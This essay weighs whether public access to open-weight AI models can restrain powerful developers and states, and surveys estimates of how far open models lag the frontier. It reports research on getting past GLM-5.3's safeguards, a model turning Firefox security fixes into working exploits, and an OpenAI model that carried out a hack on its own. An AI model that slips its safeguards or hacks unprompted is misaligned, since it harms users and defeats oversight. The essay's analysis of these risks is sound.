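Katherine Boyle of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz writes more about force, but mostly wants the government to have it. In *The Right to Bear Technology* (2025), Boyle argues that the Second Amendment is how Americans enforce the First, and that technology "by its very nature, is force". Much of the essay recounts Silicon Valley's history as an arms supplier. In 1960 Lockheed, which made the Polaris missile, had six times as many employees in Sunnyvale as Hewlett-Packard, and in 1965 the Defense Department bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits. Boyle wants technology companies to keep building "in service of the national interest". In Madison's terms, this is an argument for a better-equipped army. Boyle does mention a right to use technology as leverage "and if necessary, force", but doesn't say against whom.

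Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, worries about domination by a government, a laboratory or the AI. In *All Watched Over*, posted on the blog Windows on Theory in July 2026, he writes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence". He credits checks and balances for American liberty, since not all the presidents were saints or geniuses. He also concedes that AI is moving towards concentration. Computers became a tool of personal freedom in the 1970s by getting smaller and cheaper, while AI systems get more capable by using more compute in ever larger data centres.

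Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar case in *Balance of power* (December 2025). Buterin fears big government, big business and the mob alike. He wants people to deliberately spread technology and control over it, because he expects growing economies of scale to otherwise favour whoever is already largest. Neither Barak nor Buterin sets out step by step how an ordinary person's AI would stop an abuse.

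The best-funded advocates are the signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026 that Microsoft published. Well over a hundred companies and organisations signed it. They argue that open weights lower costs, let customers avoid dependence on one supplier, and allow outsiders to study how models behave. They come closest to Madison's argument when they warn that closed models leave "critical technology in the hands of a few providers". Several signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, are among those few providers. The letter doesn't propose a way to restrain these companies, and they would be unlikely to sign it if it did.

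Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrated the argument from autonomy better the following month in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He calls open weights "the only way an AI can truly be the user's property". He thinks that if AI becomes central to the economy, owning it could be the difference between living as free yeomen and living as corporate serfs. A yeoman owned the land he farmed, so no landlord could evict him for his opinions. The comparison is about independence from companies, and Alexander himself is neutral on open weights.

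The bluntest claim about resisting tyranny comes from a reader's comment on the forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* The commenter goes further than any of the better-known advocates, arguing that ordinary people have political power only because they can hurt the powerful, and that they will need some way to do so in future.

These writers suggest five ways public access might restrain a standing power. The methods require different kinds of access, and they don't all work against the same opponent.

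### Economic independence

Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to manage its records, and the provider doubles the price or demands the right to train on patients' data. The hospital has to accept if no other model can do the job, but it can leave if an open-weight model works nearly as well. A provider that knows this has less reason to impose such terms. Customers don't need courage or organisation for this to work, because each can leave separately and for selfish reasons.

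If the option of switching to open-weight models restrains developers, the price of hosted access should fall soon after an open-weight model reaches the same level, and developers should relax terms that customers dislike. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses already make wide use of Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier. This wide use helps make restraint possible but doesn't show that it is happening. Better evidence would be a developer cutting a price or removing a condition because customers had left.

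This independence also doesn't extend to the most capable models. The signatories of the July letter expect customers to keep paying for those when they have "genuine frontier problems", and to use open-weight models for everything else. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running tracker from an AI research group, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the frontier since January 2026. Models that far behind may still be quite adequate for managing hospital records.

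Customers who escape one supplier may come to depend on another. The committee describes China's release of open-weight models as a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent, and finds that the companies have begun to charge for what they built up this way. Copies already downloaded will keep running whatever Beijing decides, so users depend on China for updates and newer models.

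Economic independence mainly restrains developers, because a state doesn't need customers. A state can act through companies that do, however. If a government orders a provider to cut off a newspaper, the newspaper can carry on if it has its own copy of a model. Kopel's account of desegregation shows that money can influence people whom troops do not, and an organisation with fewer needs is harder to pressure. Still, citizens' independence from a government doesn't make the government depend on them. Serbia's rulers fell because they needed soldiers who refused orders, and citizens no longer needing the government's software would not have brought them down.

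### Scrutiny of the powerful

The July letter's signatories have in mind the scrutiny of models. Anyone with a model's weights can test it, look for hidden faults and publish the results. SaferAI, a nonprofit, did something like this with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set it. This finding is useful, but it concerns a model that Z.ai had already released. A standing power's most dangerous model is likely to be one it has kept to itself, which outsiders can't download and inspect.

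A more promising use of AI is to monitor what the standing power does. Governments publish more contracts, budgets and regulations than most newsrooms can read. An AI system can read them all and flag a payment or rule change that looks odd. A reporter or opposition legislator then checks it and makes it public, and voters, courts or investors respond. Hamilton expected state legislatures to do this monitoring, but with AI, a local paper or campaign group might do some of it.

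If this is right, small organisations should begin to uncover abuses that once took a large staff to find, and do so sooner. Officials might also start to hide more, which would be evidence that scrutiny was hurting them. The mechanism works best on a democratic state, because a developer has to publish much less and a dictatorship can jail reporters. Hosted access is good enough for most of this work, but it is a poor choice for investigating whoever hosts the model.

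An investigation restrains a developer or a state only if the public acts on its findings, and that is the least reliable step. After 1945, Americans knew a great deal about their standing army and voted to keep paying for it. Counting the abuses that stopped after exposure would therefore show whether the check works.

### Self-defence against hacking and propaganda

A developer or state may not need soldiers to control people if it can read its opponents' messages, shut down their services or persuade the public that nothing is wrong. People with capable AI could find flaws in their own software before an attacker does, spot forged messages and check official claims. Each failed attack wastes the attacker's time and may expose the attempt.

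This mechanism has an advantage over muskets, because a few competent defenders can protect millions of people. When somebody fixes a flaw in a widely used program, the fix protects everyone who installs the update, including people who own no AI and belong to no organisation.

The best evidence that AI helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had judged too dangerous for general release. In its first update on the project, Anthropic reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks had put out more than five times its usual number of patches in one release, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. But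 the defenders were mostly large companies using a model the public couldn't get, so these results don't directly support the case for public access.

People can use AI to defend themselves against developers, states and ordinary criminals. To defend against a developer, they need AI that the developer doesn't run, which in practice means an open-weight model or one hosted by a rival. Good software security offers only limited protection against a state, because the police can still arrest someone whose phone is secure.

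Propaganda is harder to assess. If public access to AI weakens it, researchers should find that people who can choose their own AI assistant believe fewer official falsehoods than people who have only a state-approved one. The effect might well be small, since people can also choose an assistant that tells them what they want to hear.

### Organising

Resistance involves a lot of clerical work. Somebody has to find the people who share a grievance, keep the lists, draft and translate the demands, answer frightened members' legal questions and make sure the strike fund pays out. Movements without money often do this badly, and AI could do much of it for very little money. A good model would give a tenants' union at least something like the clerks that state governments had in Madison's time.

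Campaigns should then form faster, last longer and include people whom organisers could not previously reach. But by Chenoweth's count, nonviolent campaigns shrank in the same years that mobile phones and social media made it much easier to summon a crowd. Perhaps those tools let movements gather crowds before they had built organisations that could run a strike. AI might have the same effect, or it might help movements build those organisations.

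Organising can restrain either a developer or a state. A developer needs engineers and customers, who can stop working for it or buying from it. A state depends on many more people, but it can punish those who refuse to cooperate. The choice of access matters more here than for most other uses, because a hosted model leaves the organisers' plans on the provider's computers, where the provider may read them and a state may demand them. Running a model on the organisers' own machine avoids this. The clearest sign of success would be a strike or boycott that held together where the same group had earlier failed for lack of administration. Even then, the AI would have done only the administrative work, and members would still need to accept someone's right to call the strike or boycott.

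### Force or disruption

The commenter on the forum post argues that the masses became politically relevant when a peasant could learn to shoot a knight dead. Their "threat-value", the ability to harm those above them, protected them in a way that economic usefulness never had, because a person can be "mining for diamonds and still be a slave". The commenter doesn't expect a small group ever to defeat the strongest powers, even with advanced AI, but thinks it might be able to hurt them. The commenter considers that a good thing, because rulers who know that abuse may bring retaliation will abuse people less.

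This is historically doubtful. Royal armies in early modern Europe also used firearms, and most European peasants could not vote until centuries after the musket was introduced.

The logic also has a gap, because a threat restrains a ruler only if the ruler can avoid the harm by behaving better. Whoever makes the threat must therefore be able to call it off. The commenter's example is North Korea, whose government uses nuclear weapons to deter foreign powers while its citizens have no means of threatening the government. The regime can promise not to attack if it is left alone, because a single authority controls the weapons. A million strangers who can each do serious damage cannot make such a promise, since none of them can speak for the others. A ruler who expects attacks regardless gains nothing by restraint and has a ready excuse for repression. Deterrence by the public therefore needs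 the organisation that Madison assumed, perhaps more than any other mechanism does.

Force is also a strange way to restrain a developer. Customers, courts and regulators can do it with far less harm, and the state would treat an attack on a company as a crime. Force is the last resort Madison described only when used against a state that its voters no longer control. Successful deterrence is hard to observe, so the most convincing evidence might be a ruler's private papers that recorded a plan abandoned for fear of AI-equipped resistance.

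### Who gets hurt?

All five uses draw on the same weights. A developer can train a model to refuse criminals before releasing it, but Alexander points out that anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. Releasing a model that helps a union or a local newspaper therefore also makes it available to criminals. Whether the release restrains power or only creates danger depends partly on whom those criminals can reach.

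Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before the fix reaches users, and that code can reveal the flaw. In an October 2026 experiment for Epoch AI, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could exploit this delay. They used GLM-5.3, the successor to the model SaferAI had tested. After the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and trials, the model produced working attacks on all six recent releases of the Firefox browser that they tried, for about $1,000 of compute each. None of the companies providing the model stopped them. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending, though the researchers don't regard that as strong evidence of safety.

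Firefox has about 200 million users, and very few of them are states or large AI companies, which have security staff and can usually install updates quickly. Households, small firms and town councils are slower. A weapon that works best on people who update late will mostly hit bystanders, including the people public access is supposed to protect.

Other research on the same model also found it easy to misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques all failed against the safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison. They accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security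 Institute (AISI) says that releasing the weights of highly cyber-capable models creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. It sees some benefit in open models lagging behind closed ones, because the lag gives defenders who have the best closed models time to prepare.

Defenders also have trouble using what they find. According to its disclosure dashboard, by 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects to their maintainers and knew of 629 that had been fixed, about one in eight. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without saying so. Even so, AI seems to be finding flaws faster than people are fixing them, and the Firefox results suggest that users can remain exposed after a flaw is fixed.

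The strongest evidence for defence comes from formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has some property for every input within stated limits, whereas ordinary testing checks only some inputs. Formal verification used to take experts years, so hardly anyone did it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, used Claude to prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries, the shared components from which programmers build larger programs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

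If somebody proves that a component cannot fail in a certain way, even a more capable attacker can't make it fail in that way, so the defender doesn't need comparable AI to prevent that failure. Most other security depends on the defender's AI keeping up with the attacker's, and is weaker when the defender is four months behind.

The guarantees are fairly narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points in those libraries, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. They don't protect against a stolen password or a program that runs as written but does the wrong thing, and proving a whole browser safe would be a much larger job. The work also came from a frontier developer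 using its own model, but this matters less because anyone who has a machine-checkable proof can verify it without trusting whoever produced it.

Neither result settles whether AI favours attack or defence, and Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about the overall balance. In the near term, attackers probably have the advantage against ordinary users, since they can exploit a flaw in days while a fix may take weeks to reach everyone. In the longer term, proof could favour defenders in the parts of software where it works. Biology has no obvious equivalent, because nobody can update the human immune system that quickly.

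### The case against arming everyone

The forum post that prompted the comment about threat-value argues for the opposite conclusion. Its author expects advanced AI to make extremely destructive weapons cheap, and the cost of training such AI to fall quickly. In the author's view, defending against some of these weapons will be impossible or ruinously expensive. Preparing for several pandemics at once, for example, costs far more than starting two. Mutual deterrence can hold between a few states but breaks down as the number of armed parties grows. The author concludes that the only remaining option is to stop the weapons from spreading, which requires a central authority with a lasting advantage over everyone else. Ordinary people could still use AI after that authority had removed or restricted the dangerous parts.

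Madison's check required most of the half million citizens to be loyal and willing to turn out, and a few scoundrels among them made no difference. But if citizens held a weapon that one person could use to kill millions, even one scoundrel could cause that many deaths. Suppose a million people hold such a weapon and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63 percent. With ten million holders, it would be a near certainty.

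David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute applies the objection to current policy in *Balance of terror*, published by Open Forum. He is answering Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who has called a balance of power the foundation of safety. Wroe observes that strategists struggled to keep nuclear deterrence stable with two main players, and Zuckerberg's plan has 8.3 billion. Even if a balance eventually emerged, the world might suffer a great deal of damage first. Wroe also notes that Zuckerberg makes an exception for biological threats, and doubts that a strategy that needs this exception can be relied on elsewhere.

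The first reply is that the central authority would be dangerous too. The forum post acknowledges this but argues that most people would probably be all right. AI would produce so much that giving everyone a good life would cost rulers very little, and only a few of them would need to want to do it. Those few could protect their generosity by threatening to retaliate against colleagues who tried to end it. The commenter answers that people also have an urge to dominate others, which is often stronger than their urge to be kind. The commenter's argument is stronger, because the post relies on rulers' threats against each other to protect everyone else, who would have no threat to make and no way to replace a patron who changed their mind.

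But the commenter assumes that small groups will be able to harm the strongest powers but never destroy them, and dismisses bioweapons as too slow. Much of the disagreement is about whether there is a limit to the damage a few people can do. If there is, a society might reasonably accept some damage to avoid being ruled by whoever holds the best AI, but otherwise no amount of restraint by rulers is worth the risk. Nobody has established where the limit is, and it may be quite low for hacking and very high for engineered disease.

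Barak instead appeals to past experience. Governments have often cited threats, some of them real, to justify taking away people's freedom. There were Soviet spies in McCarthy's time, and the National Security Agency was pursuing actual terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. Barak thinks the loss of liberty was still not worth it. He works on AI safety and wants safeguards, but he wants people to judge both the risks and the remedies by evidence. Buterin proposes building defences that everyone can use, to make a world with many powerful actors safer. The forum post rejects this approach because a single weapon without a defence would defeat it. The 123 libraries are an early success for Buterin's approach in one area.

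Wroe's own alternative is that elected governments could regulate AI responsibly and answer to voters for it. He accuses the advocates of sleight of hand for offering only open access or central domination. His reply is good if the standing power is a developer but much weaker if it is the state, because the regulator is then the party that needs checking. Patrick Henry raised the same difficulty about letting Congress arm the militia.

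### A ban after the first disaster

Broad access might also fail for a political reason. Alexander predicts that governments will tolerate open-weight models until somebody uses one to cause a disaster, and will then ban them. He draws on 9/11, the COVID pandemic and a 2026 hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face to argue that people refuse to make small sacrifices to prepare for a threat, then accept almost any sacrifice once it has struck.

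Alexander expects criminal hackers to do billions of dollars of damage before everyone panics. He argues that the warning for bioterrorism will come early. The median death toll in the attacks by non-state groups that he looked up is zero, and AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier. He expects that an attack that kills two people instead of one will be enough for a ban, so he sees little point in campaigning for one now. He would be shocked if defenders prevented even a small disaster, but thinks the benefits of open weights are large enough that defenders deserve the chance to try.

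Alexander raises the main objection himself. Bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving quickly, so there may be no attempted attack between the model that doubles an attack's effect and the one that multiplies it by a thousand, and the first warning would then be the catastrophe. He thinks AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking will alarm people first in any event. This is plausible, but the argument depends heavily on smaller attacks or hacking coming before a catastrophe.

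Events in the United States during 2026 fit the prediction only loosely. In July, after an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own, members of the House reacted as quickly as Alexander would expect, introducing a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). More hacks by AI agents followed, but in September President Trump was still defending a hands-off policy, arguing that regulation would help China (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). The House Homeland Security Committee was alarmed by Chinese open-weight models, but its first recommendation was to build an American alternative. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance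 was lobbying Congress to keep open-weight models available, so the industry evidently thinks a ban is possible.

None of this is a fair test of Alexander's prediction, which concerns a disaster that the public can trace to a downloaded model. The July hack involved a developer's own model, so a ban on open weights would have been an odd response. No disaster of the kind Alexander describes has yet forced governments to decide whether to ban open weights.

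A ban would also work unevenly, because criminals would keep their copies while hospitals, newspapers and unions would mostly obey the law, delete theirs, and go back to hosted models on whatever terms the providers and the government allowed. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance already believes that nobody can keep AI's offensive hacking abilities out of the wrong hands, so organisations must strengthen their defences.

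## How far behind the best models are the ones the public can hold?

Madison's parity premise was easier to satisfy in 1788 because muskets changed slowly. British infantry carried much the same design for about a century, so a militiaman with an old musket had nearly as good a weapon as a soldier with a new one. AI models become outdated in months, so whether citizens have comparable AI depends on how far downloadable models are behind the best ones and how much difference a few months make.

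### How researchers measure the lag

The usual measure is capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Researchers test many models on the same benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and usually combine the scores into one index. They then find the best open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it.

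In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the lag with an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December nobody had released a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

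A lag measured this way grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Measuring it on release day therefore makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI avoided this problem by averaging how far behind the best available open-weight model was on each day from 1 January to 28 May. The average lag was four months. Because index scores are uncertain, it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

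All these methods are retrospective. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 LessWrong post by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, explains that a lag can be measured only after an open-weight model reaches a score that a closed model passed earlier. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several benchmarks in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. No open-weight model has yet matched today's best closed models. Researchers can therefore find out the age of the frontier model that today's best open-weight model resembles, but not how long the public will wait for an open-weight model as good as today's best closed ones.

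### The main estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its estimate the following May, four months, is well within that interval, so the lag may not have grown.

Open-weight models are further behind in cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. In October 2026 Epoch AI judged GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, to be level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That summer AISI, the British government's institute, had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company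 network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the simulation as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that type.

| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
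| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General index, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

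These figures are for large models that need specialised hardware. Models small enough for a consumer graphics card reach frontier performance within about a year, according to an Epoch AI analysis from August 2025.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, scored 128 on Epoch AI's index when the best closed model scored 130. The difference was not statistically significant, so Epoch AI counted the lag as zero. Raschka, who uses a different index and requires an open-weight model to reach the closed model's score, puts the same model 71 days behind.

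Epoch AI's four-month figure may understate the gap for the same reason. Epoch AI found in the same analysis that the best closed model was ahead by an average of 8 points. It calculates elsewhere that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months, which is closer to the result of its stricter test.

The lag also changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that it moves in cycles. A leading developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Chinese developers now make most of the best open-weight models. Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have been 4 to 14 months behind American ones since 2023, and 7 months behind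 on average.

The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 of them. According to the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Someone could report only those 12 and claim that the public already had a better model than Fable 5. Similarly, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark for finding known security flaws but trailed both at developing working attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

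### Do benchmarks flatter open-weight models?

Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, deliberately or by accident, while a private benchmark's questions are kept secret. *How far behind are open models* found lags of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public scores exaggerate how good open-weight models are. It speculates that the gap is wider still in real work. It also says the private figure could be too high, because some testers protect their questions by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which don't always run them properly.

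Developers of open-weight models can also use distillation, which means sending a closed model many requests and training their own model on the answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, estimates that this may let a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less compute. Ho doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, which is roughly what some Chinese developers face.

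Distillation can make a model look better than it is, because some abilities are easier to copy than others. In Ho's results for copies of DeepSeek R1 in several sizes, the smallest copy scored 84 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, while R1 scored 97 percent. On the harder AIME contest, the copy scored 29 percent and R1 scored 80. Someone who looked only at MATH would think the copy was nearly as good as the original. This is an extreme case because that copy was tiny. A copy almost as large as R1 kept most of its ability on both tests.

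A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that distilled models appear comparable only "on select benchmarks". Noah Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's cyber skills. The newsletter Interconnects concluded in *Kimi K3* that distillation accounted for at most a fairly small part of that model's strength.

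Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks distillation gets too much attention. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) points out that developers also buy practice environments, in which a model learns by trial and error. The leading American companies pay very high prices for new ones, and developers a little behind buy them later at a steep discount. This works well for coding, where there is plenty of public material. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle more with accounting, law and healthcare, where the data is private, but says there is little evidence yet. If he is right, the lag could be largest in the work that unions, newspapers and campaign groups most need done.

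For Madison's argument, it matters whether a model's abilities hold up in use, not how it got them. The private benchmarks are the better guide to that, so six months or more seems a safer working estimate of the lag in general ability than three. Open-weight models still have real abilities. GLM-5.3 turned real Firefox fixes into working attacks, which training for a benchmark would not explain.

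### Models the public cannot test

All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can already use. A standing power also has the models its developers haven't released. If a developer uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after that, the public is five months behind the developer. Customers with hosted access are two months behind, because they can use the model once it is released.

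Raschka and Epoch AI both acknowledge this limitation. Epoch AI notes that leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Developers can also release a model but restrict some of its abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model but, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), at first limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

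Outsiders got an unusually clear view of an unreleased model through its work in mathematics. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by the model on 6 October 2026, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more discoveries, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain computing problems are.

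These results show the least that OpenAI's models could do in October. But nobody can tell from a proof when a model first became able to produce it, and researchers need that date to calculate the lag. OpenAI also has good reason to publicize its models' mathematical ability, while the owner of a model that could help in a struggle for power has more reason to hide that ability.

The findings on cryptography are closer to that case. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

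Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on, so publishing them in full could have helped criminals exploit them. The companies were probably right to withhold the details, but two developers and a government still knew something important about everyone's security that nobody else could check.

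The hidden gap probably differs between developers and states. A developer that holds back its best model loses sales and gives rivals time to catch up, which limits how long it will wait. A state has no customers to lose, and it can learn what developers find without building a model itself, as the US government did here. A government that knew of a weakness in common ciphers could read people's messages until they changed systems. But the US government publicly urged everyone to move faster to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses, which suggests it didn't mainly want to exploit them.

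Outside reviewers haven't solved the problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern commercially and perhaps for safety, but those developers include the makers of open-weight models. The secrecy therefore prevents the public from measuring the gap and makes the gap harder to close.

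### What a few months are worth

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) helps show how much AI can improve in a few months. OpenAI estimated how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could complete research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate without help rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October.

Suppose that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose steadily, by a little over three percentage points a month, and that an open-weight model a certain number of months behind would do as well as those agents did that many months earlier. In October, a model three months behind would then have completed about 36 percent of the tasks, one six months behind about 26 percent, and one seven months behind 23 percent, half the rate of OpenAI's agents.

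How much that matters depends on whether people are available to help. Out of a hundred tasks, the October agents would leave 54 for people to finish and the March agents would leave 77. An organisation with the March agents could still get everything done if its staff were willing to finish about 43 percent more tasks than they would with the October agents.

Some projects need three such tasks done in a row with nobody stepping in. If success on each task is independent of the others, the October agents would finish about 10 percent of these projects and the March agents about 1 percent. The seven-month lag becomes an eightfold disadvantage, so a lag matters most in long jobs that run without supervision.

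The example is rough because OpenAI measured tasks from its own research, and staff may have changed what they gave the agents as the agents improved. The average also combines very different results for different types of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

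Lyptus Research found a similar lag in hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used 291 tasks to estimate the length of hacking task that models could handle, measured by how long a human would need. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models also trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks about half as long.

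### If progress speeds up

The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same, because the gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this feature had improved by 6 points a year. At the slower rate, a four-month lag puts open-weight models 2 points behind, and at the faster rate nearly 5. If the rate doubled again, the same lag would put them more than 9 points behind.

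If the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, open-weight models that lag by 5.7 months can handle tasks half as long. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag didn't change, open-weight models could handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

Progress seems to be speeding up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from AI doing AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measurement is also getting harder, even for models the public can use.

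If progress doubled in speed, open-weight developers would have to halve their lag to keep the gap in ability from growing. Using AI in their own research will help, but Ho points out that the leading companies can run more copies of better models, so research by AI could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stays the same. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so other developers would have less to learn from if the leading companies kept their best models to themselves or a few chosen customers.

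The best evidence that open-weight developers are catching up is AISI's finding that the lag in cyber skills fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's October estimate of 6–7 months is at the upper end of AISI's 2026 range. None of these estimates suggests that the lag is shrinking fast enough to offset a doubling in the speed of progress.

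### When an older model is good enough

Many useful tasks need a fixed level of ability. A model that can read a town's contracts and detect that one supplier always wins doesn't get worse at this when Anthropic releases a better one. Once open-weight models are good enough for such a task, people can keep using them however much better the best models become.

A software developer who commented on *How far behind are open models* has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses a much smaller open-weight model, because it automates the boring work while forcing a person to keep track of the code. The developer expects open-weight models to remain useful once they pass certain thresholds, regardless of how far they lag behind the best models.

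Some defences, such as machine-checked proofs, keep working however good the attacker's model becomes. The public depended on the developers and the government for the warning about the December weaknesses, but people don't need an AI capable of finding those weaknesses to protect themselves. They can do so by installing the newer cryptography, which the companies say the weaknesses don't affect.

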